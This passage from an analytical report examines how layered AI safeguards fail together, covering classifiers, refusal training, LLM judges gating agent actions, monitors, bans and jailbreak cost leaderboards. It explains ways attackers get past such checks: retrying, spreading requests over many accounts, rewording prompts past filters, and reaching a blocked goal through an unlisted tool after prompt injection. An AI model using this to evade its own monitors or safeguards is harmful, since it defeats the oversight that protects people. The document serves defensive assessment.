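A safeguard would get no credit if it failed any of these tests or if nobody had run them. This would rule out the credit that AIVSS allows for a good result in a general test. A safeguard that passed could lower the rating by at most one band, unless the developer had good evidence for more. This limit would be a convention, much like the factor of ten in the British guidance.

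The NRC's force-on-force inspections, in which a mock attacking team tests a nuclear plant's guards, suggest a way to check whether safeguards are dependable against deliberate attackers. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be to give skilled testers the bypass that beat the classifier and have them attack the remaining safeguards. An ordinary set of test prompts would be a much weaker basis for crediting those safeguards.

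The NRC also makes sure that a plant with a security gap adds compensatory measures until it fixes the problem. These measures, which may include extra armed guards, must provide equivalent protection. A developer could similarly restrict the affected capability to vetted users while engineers repair a classifier. This differs from taking credit for an existing safeguard because the developer adds protection in response to the finding.

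Rules without numbers lose some of the fourth position's advantages. An assessor can't use them to add up many small gaps, or to tell whether a safeguard reduces risk by a factor of 20 or 2,000. Two assessors may also disagree about whether safeguards are independent enough, but they would have to argue about specific evidence, such as whether refusal training stops what the classifier misses, and another test could often settle it. Independence will usually be the hardest rule to satisfy, because two safeguards with separate code and teams can still learn the same blind spots.

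## Do AI safeguards fail together?

To find out whether two safeguards share blind spots, a developer can run the same harmful requests through both and record what each one misses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the misses. If ρ is 0, the safeguards miss requests independently. If it is 1, they miss exactly the same ones. The share of requests that both miss is:

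Joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)]

If two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ fail independently, both miss a harmful request with probability p₁ × p₂, and any difference from that figure is due to correlation. Suppose a classifier and refusal training each miss 10% of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.5. Together they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, instead of the 1% expected under independence. Refusal training therefore misses 55% of the requests that the classifier misses. It stops only 45% of those requests, compared with 90% of all harmful requests.

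Improving both safeguards may do little to reduce the share of one safeguard's misses that the other also misses. If both miss rates fell from 10% to 1% and the correlation (ρ) stayed at 0.5, this conditional miss rate would still be 50.5%. Unlike β in the beta-factor model, ρ can be negative. For the ten types of exploit request, ρ is −0.67 with full redundancy, 0.17 with partial overlap and 1 with no overlap. Even at 0.17, refusal training misses half of what the classifier misses, because it misses 40% of all ten types.

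A low ρ can be misleading if the miss rates are very different. If a classifier misses 1% of requests and a monitor misses 20%, including every one that the classifier misses, the monitor is useless as a backup, but ρ is only about 0.2. An assessor deciding how much credit to give should use the conditional miss rate instead.

### Outages and bypasses

If the classifier crashes, refusal training must handle every harmful request, and it misses 10% of them. If an attacker finds a way past the classifier, refusal training may face only the kind of request the classifier tends to miss, and it misses 55% of those. The table shows the share of harmful requests that get through in each situation.

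| Situation | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both safeguards working | 1% | 5.5% |
| Classifier switched off | 10% | 10% |
| Every attacker can get past the classifier | 10% | 55% |

Correlation makes an outage less serious but a bypass much worse. Losing the classifier in an outage adds 4.5 percentage points when ρ is 0.5 and 9 points when ρ is 0, because a correlated classifier was contributing less. A bypass adds 49.5 points when ρ is 0.5 and 9 points when ρ is 0.

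An assessor who assumes that safeguards fail independently may underrate a classifier bypass. They might switch off the classifier, measure how often refusal training fails on a standard set of harmful requests, and assume it fails equally often on requests that bypass the classifier. If the two safeguards' failures had a correlation of 0.5, that test would show 10% of requests getting through when the right figure was 55%.

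The 55% itself depends on the assumption that requests using the bypass resemble the ones the classifier ordinarily misses, and they may not. If the technique exploits a quirk of the classifier, such as a file format it can't read, the underlying requests may be ordinary and refusal training might miss only 10% of them. A technique that hides a request's purpose from any language model could defeat refusal training almost every time. The only way to find out is to test refusal training on requests that use the technique.

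### Hard requests are enough to cause correlation

Safeguards can fail together without sharing a flaw. Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful requests are blatant, and two safeguards always catch them. The other 200 are subtle, and each safeguard misses a random half of them, independently of the other. Each safeguard therefore misses 100 requests, or 10%. If the misses were independent across all 1,000 requests, both safeguards would be expected to miss 10 of the same requests. Instead, they both miss 50, a quarter of the subtle ones. The conditional miss rate is 50% and ρ is 0.44.

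Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a general version of this at NASA. They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to the same specification. An input's difficulty is the share of those programs that fail on it. On average, two randomly chosen programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the excess is exactly the variance of difficulty across inputs. In the 1,000-request example, the variance is 0.04, which accounts for the difference between 1% and 5%. The excess disappears only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for harmful requests.

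Littlewood and Miller extended this work in 1989 to programs deliberately developed in different ways. An input that is difficult for one method may be easy for another. Depending on how the two kinds of difficulty vary together, both programs can fail on the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a keyword filter misses 20% of euphemistic requests but no blunt ones, while another safeguard misses 20% of blunt requests but no euphemistic ones. On an even mixture, each misses 10%, so independent failures would let 1% of requests past both, but in fact none get past both. This is the best argument for combining safeguards that work differently, but someone has to check that they find different inputs difficult.

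In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested what happens when people merely work separately. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

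Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed whenever the second did. The shared mistakes involved students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

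About half of the faults affected two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that testing tends to remove unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. AI developers could produce the same effect if they all test and patch their safeguards against the same public jailbreaks. The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson conclude that redundancy may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

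They also point out that, in operation, it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input. This also applies to rating a known gap, since an attacker benefits just as much from a request that is hard for every safeguard as from a flaw in shared training data. The cause matters more when the developer decides what to do about the gap. Retraining one safeguard on different data could remove a shared flaw, but if the requests are hard in themselves, a new classifier will probably struggle with them too.

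### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured these effects for language models. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and tried to get it to comply with 100 harmful requests, then did the same with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. Both models are small and date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, and the methods and the mistakes they expose are more useful.

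An automated attack used knowledge of the safeguard in place to search for prompts that would get past it. One version placed combinations of stock sentences around the request. Another used a language model to reword the request based on the target's replies. The table shows how often each version succeeded against Vicuna, pooled over three runs.

| Safeguard | What it does | Sentence-combining attack | Rewording attack |
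| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal states | 73% | 21% |
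| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with an unusual surface pattern | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same as the middle-layer probe, earlier in the model | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities. The first is whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each safeguard when free to write a different prompt for each safeguard. The second is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which the joint-miss formula describes. The third is how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards working together. They admit that an earlier version of their work measured the first but described it as safeguards failing on the same inputs.

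The experiment can't show that any pair of safeguards fails together more than the attack would produce by itself. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack twice against Vicuna with no safeguard, the two sets of successes had an average correlation of 0.620. Only five pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094.

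Differences in request difficulty explained 71% of the average correlation, which fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. On Llama 2, they explained only 34%. The rest could come from a weakness the safeguards share, the way the benchmark was built, or errors by the automated grader. An annotator's labels for several hundred responses moved the baseline to 0.594, and then no pair of safeguards exceeded it.

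To rate a bypass, an assessor needs to know which prompts both safeguards miss, and here the correlation can be misleading in a different way. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, both with each other and with having no safeguard, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts.

A safeguard can even block most of the prompts and add almost no protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800, yet its results correlated at 0.965 with the unprotected model's, because most of the blocked prompts wouldn't have worked anyway. Similarly, a developer rating a gap could give a monitor too much credit for flagging 64% of the requests that get past a classifier, if refusal training would have stopped nearly all of those requests.

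The guard model provided so much of the protection against the sentence-combining attack that the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. The attack beat those six together 57% of the time. Combining their separate results would have predicted 47%, and the best of the six alone let through 65%. Adding the other five therefore reduced successful attacks by about seven points, less than half of the predicted gain. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

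The extra layers also left more harmless prompts unanswered. With the guard model included, the full stack failed to answer 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% that at least one of the seven safeguards refused on its own. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that later ones see, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused separately.

### How much is the guard model worth?

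The guard model reduced the sentence-combining attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. An assessor who saw only that result could reasonably credit it with cutting risk by a factor of about 25. But the rewording attack succeeded 19% of the time with the guard and 22% without it, and that result would justify almost no credit.

The rewording attack tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the sentence-combining attack. This explains why it did worse against most of the safeguards, but makes its result against the guard model more striking. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard flagged combinations of stock sentences as jailbreak attempts but classified reworded requests as harmless. The comparison with 22% may make the guard look slightly weaker than it is because, at least in the sentence-combining attack, searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already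 worked on the bare model.

The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, did not help against the sentence-combining attack but cut the rewording attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer that had tested only one of these attacks would have kept the safeguard that worked against it and might have discarded the other.

The same thing happened with the likelihood filter. It blocked every prompt to which the researchers had attached a string of machine-generated text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts they tried. The filter would therefore deserve full credit against a reported bypass of refusal training that relied on such a string, but none against a fluent version of the same bypass. An attacker who knew about the filter would presumably write the fluent version.

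### Strong safeguards are the hardest to assess

Correlation measures whether safeguards' misses coincide, so it is hard to measure for a safeguard that rarely misses. Under the sentence-combining attack, the correlations between the guard model and the other safeguards were all between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are weak evidence of independence because they mostly reflect how little the guard missed. On Llama 2, the correlations between the guard's results in different runs were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704, which vary too much to be meaningful.

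Llama 2's stronger refusals caused the same difficulty. The sentence-combining attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests without any safeguard, and the three estimates of the baseline were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, only the first estimate was available and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, but that finding did not hold after a third run. The full seven-layer stack withstood all 300 attacks, so there were no failures to compare.

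Joint failure is harder to measure for safeguards with low miss rates, which a leading developer would want to use. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of attacks and testers try 1,000. About ten get through, and refusal training stops all ten. At 95% confidence, refusal training's miss rate on attacks that pass the classifier could still be anywhere from zero to 26%. Showing that this rate is below 1% would take about 300 attacks that pass the classifier, and so about 30,000 attacks in total.

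Software engineers ran into this limit long ago. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures in software that must be extremely reliable. They also consider the subjective arguments for this assumption too weak to treat it as an axiom.

A reported bypass makes the measurement much easier because the developer can use it to produce inputs that the classifier misses, instead of waiting for rare failures. The developer can apply the researcher's wording to several hundred exploit requests, keep the ones that get past the classifier, and count how many of those are stopped by refusal training. The result covers only that technique, so it can't establish that the two safeguards are independent in general, but an assessor doesn't need to know that to rate the gap.

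### Rules and language models as gates for agents

AI agents need safeguards, or gates, that check actions such as deleting a database or publishing a password before they run. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang studied how five such gates fail. One was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: three Claude models from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

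How often the gates failed together depended on how they worked. Two of the Claude judges, Haiku and Opus, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of 0.43. When one missed an action, the other also missed it 49% of the time. The rules missed 13.4%, and both the rules and Opus missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

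Sonnet, the third Claude judge, is an even clearer example. It missed 17% of all dangerous actions but 83% of the ones that Opus missed. A developer going by Sonnet's overall miss rate would expect it to catch about five in six of the dangerous actions Opus missed, but it caught about one in six.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Haiku and Opus together are equivalent to 1.3 layers. If actions that a gate refers to a person are counted as not stopped, any two judges are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. The six correlations between judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 and were all statistically significant, while those between the rules and the judges ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 and none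 was significant.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared misses. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other. This suggests that a developer should get little credit for buying a second classifier from another supplier if both classifiers are general-purpose language models.

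A gate's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud services, which reduced their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But in stacks with three judges, the extended rules caught nothing more than the original rules had. Almost all the cases they newly caught were easy ones that all four judges had already caught. An improvement in another safeguard therefore shouldn't automatically raise the credit given to it in a severity rating.

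The results for the rules come with several limits:

- Nobody was trying to beat the gates. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.
- The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set that covered areas they weren't written for. They may fail on different actions from the judges, but they still leave a judge's mistakes uncorrected about half of the time.
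- On a set of actions from another team, where every gate missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about midway between complete dependence and independence.
- The near-zero correlations don't prove independence. Yang planned a formal test of whether they were close enough to zero, and the rules didn't pass it.

Yang also built the rules, and the three main sets of actions come from the same project. The project tuned the rules on one set and patched them after seeing cases in another, so the rules may perform better on those two sets than they would elsewhere.

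GPT-5.5 asked for human review in 47 of the 560 dangerous cases. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those cases count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is fair only if someone responds before the action runs. Changing how referrals are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

Yang's judges failed together more than Alotaibi and Ahmed could establish for their safeguards. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Yang gave every gate the same actions, whereas the 0.620 baseline concerns attacks that could adapt to each safeguard separately. Yang couldn't say how much of the correlation came from the difficulty of the actions either. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which gates Yang used to measure an action's difficulty and how Yang counted referrals. Both papers recommend testing the assembled stack instead of calculating its performance from separate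 results.

### Papers that assume a correlation

Many developers and researchers have skipped this measurement. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that papers proposing combinations of safeguards usually don't check whether the components fail on different inputs, and instead argue that they will because the components look different.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defense for government chatbots. For an attack that builds up over a conversation, Patil estimates that four of the layers have miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. Multiplying these gives a joint miss rate of 0.045%. Because several layers depend on understanding the meaning of a conversation and might miss the same attack, Patil also gives results for assumed correlation factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

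Those results show how easily an assumed correlation can lead to errors. With a factor of 0.5, Patil reports a joint miss rate of 3.5%, but the paper's formula gives about 1.2%. With a factor of 0.7, the reported rate is 8.2%, which is impossible if the estimated miss rates are right. By those estimates, the human reviewers alone stop 95% of attacks, so at most 5% can get past all four layers, however strongly the layers' failures are correlated. The factor is also a weight for moving between two extremes, not the ρ in the joint-miss formula, so a correlation from Yang's data couldn't replace it.

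Patil argues that layers borrowed from different fields, such as network security and aviation, will have less in common. Yang's results for rules and judges make this plausible for some combinations. But a semantic filter and an anomaly detector that both analyze the meaning of text may resemble two judges more than a judge and a set of rules, even if they were borrowed from different fields. Patil acknowledges that the correlation factor is an estimate and that measuring it is essential.

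When an assessor has no measurement for a particular gap and both safeguards are language models, Yang's results with Claude judges suggest assuming that the remaining safeguard stops at most about half of what the other misses, however accurate it is in general tests. Even half may be too high, because Yang used a fixed list of dangerous actions, while a real attacker can keep trying until something gets past both safeguards.

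## What is partial coverage worth against an attacker who can choose and retry?

Suppose a developer finds that refusal training stops 90% of the harmful requests that get past a classifier. The training may always stop nine out of ten types of request and never stop the tenth (coverage by type), or it may stop every type 90% of the time (coverage by rate). A test that sends each request once gives about 90% in both cases. An attacker can get past coverage by type by choosing the tenth type, and past coverage by rate by repeating the request.

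Coverage by type is worth a great deal if attackers have no use for the tenth type, but very little if that is the type they want. Its value also depends on how freely they can choose their targets. A criminal who wants to break into one particular bank needs an exploit for software that the bank runs, and is stuck if the model always refuses to write that type. Someone willing to break into any company can use whichever exploit the model will write.

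A safeguard that blocks only a percentage of attempts gives less protection the more times an attacker can retry. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five attempts, 65% for ten and 88% for 20.

This affects the researcher's finding that the model refused exploit types 1 and 2. If the researcher requested each type only once, they can't tell whether the model always refuses or refuses, say, 90% of the time. At 90%, an attacker who tried each type 20 times would have about a 77% chance of getting both exploits, and refusal training would have covered very little of the gap. The developer can find out by sending the same requests many times.

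### How independent are repeated attempts?

Some models now resist almost every attempt. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model safety results from the testing company Gray Swan, covers a red-teaming competition held in November 2026. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 231 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and six on Nemotron.

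The competition's totals suggest that attempts were not independent. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of them produced a break. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but only about a quarter of the participants did. Many of them probably gave up after a few messages. Skill and reusable techniques probably mattered too, since the 1,179 people who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each.

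Variation of this kind makes repetition less useful to a typical attacker. Suppose half of all attackers have a 20% chance on each attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 10%, but 49% of attackers succeed within 20 attempts, compared with 88% if every attacker had a 10% chance each time. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who works out from each refusal what to change has a better chance on the next attempt.

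Software can also make the attempts. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the human submissions to its bounties on biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. On eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. An outside attacker may not have a system this good, and would have to avoid being banned while using it. But a safeguard credited for taking people weeks to beat may deserve much less credit once software can beat it in two days.

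### Bans and new accounts

Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and each blocked attempt leads to a ban 20% of the time. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.1 and loses the account with probability 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%. With five accounts, the chance of at least one success is about 89%.

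The table shows how these results change with better blocking or stricter bans.

| Attempts blocked | Blocked attempts that lead to a ban | Success with one account | Success with five accounts | Accounts needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 89% | 6 |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | 63% | 12 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 99% | 20% | 5% | 22% | 47 |

Banning people after a single blocked attempt helps less here than raising the block rate from 90% to 99%, and it would punish many innocent users. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some harmless security work, so a developer that banned on the first block would lose many of the defenders it wants to help. Even under current rules, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about a tenth of those appealed.

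These calculations make three assumptions about independence and timing:

- Every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on earlier ones. An attacker who learns from the first account will do better with the second.
- A ban takes effect before the next attempt. If enforcement takes a day, the attacker may be able to make 20 attempts first, with an 88% chance of success from a single account.
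- Each account survives or fails separately. A developer that links accounts through a payment card or device may be able to close all five at once.

Identity checks mainly limit how many accounts an attacker can open. They don't change the 36% chance of success on each account, but an attacker limited to one account must buy, borrow or steal another identity to try again on a new one. If extra accounts cost a few dollars each, the six needed for a 90% chance are no obstacle. A check that raises the price to several hundred dollars would deter some attackers, though probably not a well-funded group.

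Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months. That total shows enforcement on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how much protection the bans gave, and it covers many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported countries. To estimate how much bans reduce the risk from a safeguard gap, an assessor would need to know how many attempts the relevant accounts made before they were banned and how many of their owners came back.

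### Monitoring after the answer

Suppose a monitor flags each harmful answer with probability 0.1 and the developer closes the account immediately. An attacker who needs 30 answers has only about a 4% chance of getting them all without being flagged, but one who needs a single answer will always get it.

The 4% depends on the monitor seeing all 30 requests and someone acting before the last one. A review the next day is too late to stop an attacker who collects the answers in an hour. An attacker can also defeat the monitor by spreading the requests over 30 accounts, unless the developer can link the accounts. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety roadmap that stopping coordinated espionage can require investigating patterns across many users, not only blocking individual outputs. It aims to have automated investigations of such attacks by January 2027, at first on only some of its products.

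Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations. This makes misuse spread over many requests hard to detect, because connecting the requests requires a record of them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, now in public beta, that looks for this kind of misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Until such a customer uses something like it, an assessor shouldn't assume that monitoring that works on ordinary accounts also covers that customer.

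A safeguard may also be off for some users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing from the contractor chats for 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic could still review the chats, but only after the contractors had the answers. Test results from the public product would not have applied to anyone using that route.

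### A model that checks its own conversations

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the monitor adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and what led to the assessment. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

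Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model prompted to look for misuse. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The 78% is the share of conversations flagged by the classifier that self-assessment also flags, not the share of all misuse that self-assessment catches. Suppose the classifier flags 600 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 468 of those 600. Of the 400 that the classifier missed, self-assessment might flag 300 or none, so it could be catching 77% of all misuse or only 47%. Its agreement with the classifier would be 78% either way. Measuring the true share requires harmful conversations collected without relying on either detector, for instance ones that testers create.

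At Anthropic, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. This shows that the safeguards aren't fully redundant, but it doesn't show how much misuse all of them miss.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, also objects that if an attacker has persuaded the model to answer, self-assessment relies on the same model to judge that conversation. A small, separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but the attacker's framing hasn't already worked on it. The objection is plausible, though a model may recognize misuse when asked directly, even after failing to refuse. For a reported bypass, the developer can settle this by running self-assessment on conversations where the bypass worked.

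A false-positive rate of 1% can also slow the response. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 78% of them will flag 780, along with nearly 10,000 harmless conversations. A person or an automated system has to sort these flags before the developer can ban anyone. The priority scores should help, and the 94% figure is encouraging, but the delay still affects how much credit an assessor should give monitoring.

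### The same harm by another action

Coverage by type also depends on how the developer defines the types. A safeguard may block every action on its list while the attacker gets the same result with an unlisted action. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, found an example in a simulated office, where an attacker had planted instructions in documents and messages that AI agents read.

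Owiredu-Ashley rated each run by the worst thing the agent did to further the attacker's goal:

| Level | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- |
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action |
| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | Someone gained access or privileges |
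| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that became more severe |

One defense used a filter to remove dangerous tools from an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small older model. On the usual pass/fail measure, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over 55 runs. But in one of those runs, the agent still reached the attacker's outside address with a tool that the filter had left available. The benchmark recorded a successful defense because it was checking for a different action. On the severity scale, the run was L4, the same level as most of the successful attacks without the filter.

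The filter still removed nearly all of the harm in this test, since 27 of the 55 runs caused harm at L3 or above without it. With only one failure in 55 runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 10%. But an attacker who found the remaining route could choose it every time. A developer that had given the filter full credit because of the 0% figure would have overlooked this.

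A second defense, which marks outside text so that the agent can tell it apart from the user's instructions, had a less certain effect. It lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40% over 50 runs, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Although that increase could easily be chance, it is still a good reason to report severity along with the success rate, because a safeguard that stops mostly minor attacks raises the share of severe ones among those that still succeed.

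The study also shows that detectors can agree closely and still make the same mistake. Three language models from different companies rated the runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). All three rated every L6 chain as L4, because they judged it by its worst single action and missed the escalation. There were only three such chains, but a developer relying on the judges' agreement would not have known about the errors.

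### What it costs to break four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests choice and repetition together and reports the result as a cost to the attacker. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources. They built 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer assemble another 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

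The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. A technique that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that area. The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's combinations produced 385 and 231, respectively. Neither group of combinations produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

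The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak at random, for an attacker who screens techniques cheaply before testing them fully.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
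| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline costs, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are for a jailbreak that works in at least one area. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok in cyber, compared with $206 in the table. The figures probably differ because the $24 is a simple average, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, while the table's estimates account for many of those jailbreaks being near-duplicates.

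Grok and Gemini are large-scale examples of coverage by type. Both held in biology but were jailbroken with little effort in the other four areas, so a single average would have hidden their weaknesses. The biology results are less certain than they look, because the automated grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample. At that rate, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The grader can't have been that poor on every technique, though, because ten biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 passed that bar.

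The results are good evidence that strong stacks of safeguards can make an attack much harder. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. They didn't switch off individual layers, so the test can't show how much each one contributed or rule out that better refusal training accounted for most of the effect.

"Over $14,200" is an estimated minimum. The researchers found no universal jailbreak, so they calculated the least an attacker would probably have to spend if one existed among combinations of this kind. Grok in biology has the same figure as Fable 5 because the figure mostly reflects the size of the experiment. The estimates leave out the cost of banned accounts, which could make a real attack more expensive.

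An attacker who adapts could do much better. FAR.AI's test left out methods that change an attack in response to the model's replies, and according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave says explicitly that it was not the hardest possible test. Elsewhere, Gleave and his co-author mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks.

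Earlier tests by the UK AI Security Institute had similar results. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Having to do seven hours of expert work would stop many casual attackers, but not a determined one.

FAR.AI tested these models in June and July 2026 and plans to add new ones as they come out. In more recent results from Gray Swan, each attempt to break the biological safeguards had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 72% chance against Neon. Gray Swan's figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI counts a technique only if it works on most requests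 in an area.

### Stating what a safeguard covers

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Like any general test, the index is useful for comparing models but not for rating a particular gap.

For that, the assessor needs to know which types of request the test covered, how many attempts the testers made, how many accounts an attacker could use, and how quickly the developer responds. The table uses invented test results to show how a developer might state each of these for the researcher's finding.

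| Evidence | Too vague to use | Specific enough to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request types | "Refusals cover half of the gap" | Refusal training stopped types 1 and 2 but not types 3 and 4, and type 3 is a browser exploit |
| Attempts | "The model refuses these requests" | Testers made 300 attempts at each of types 1 and 2, rewording after every refusal, and none succeeded |
| Accounts | "We ban repeat offenders" | Test accounts lasted about four blocked attempts, and each new account needs a separate identity check |
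| Time to response | "Monitoring caught the activity" | Suspension came 22 hours after the first working exploit |

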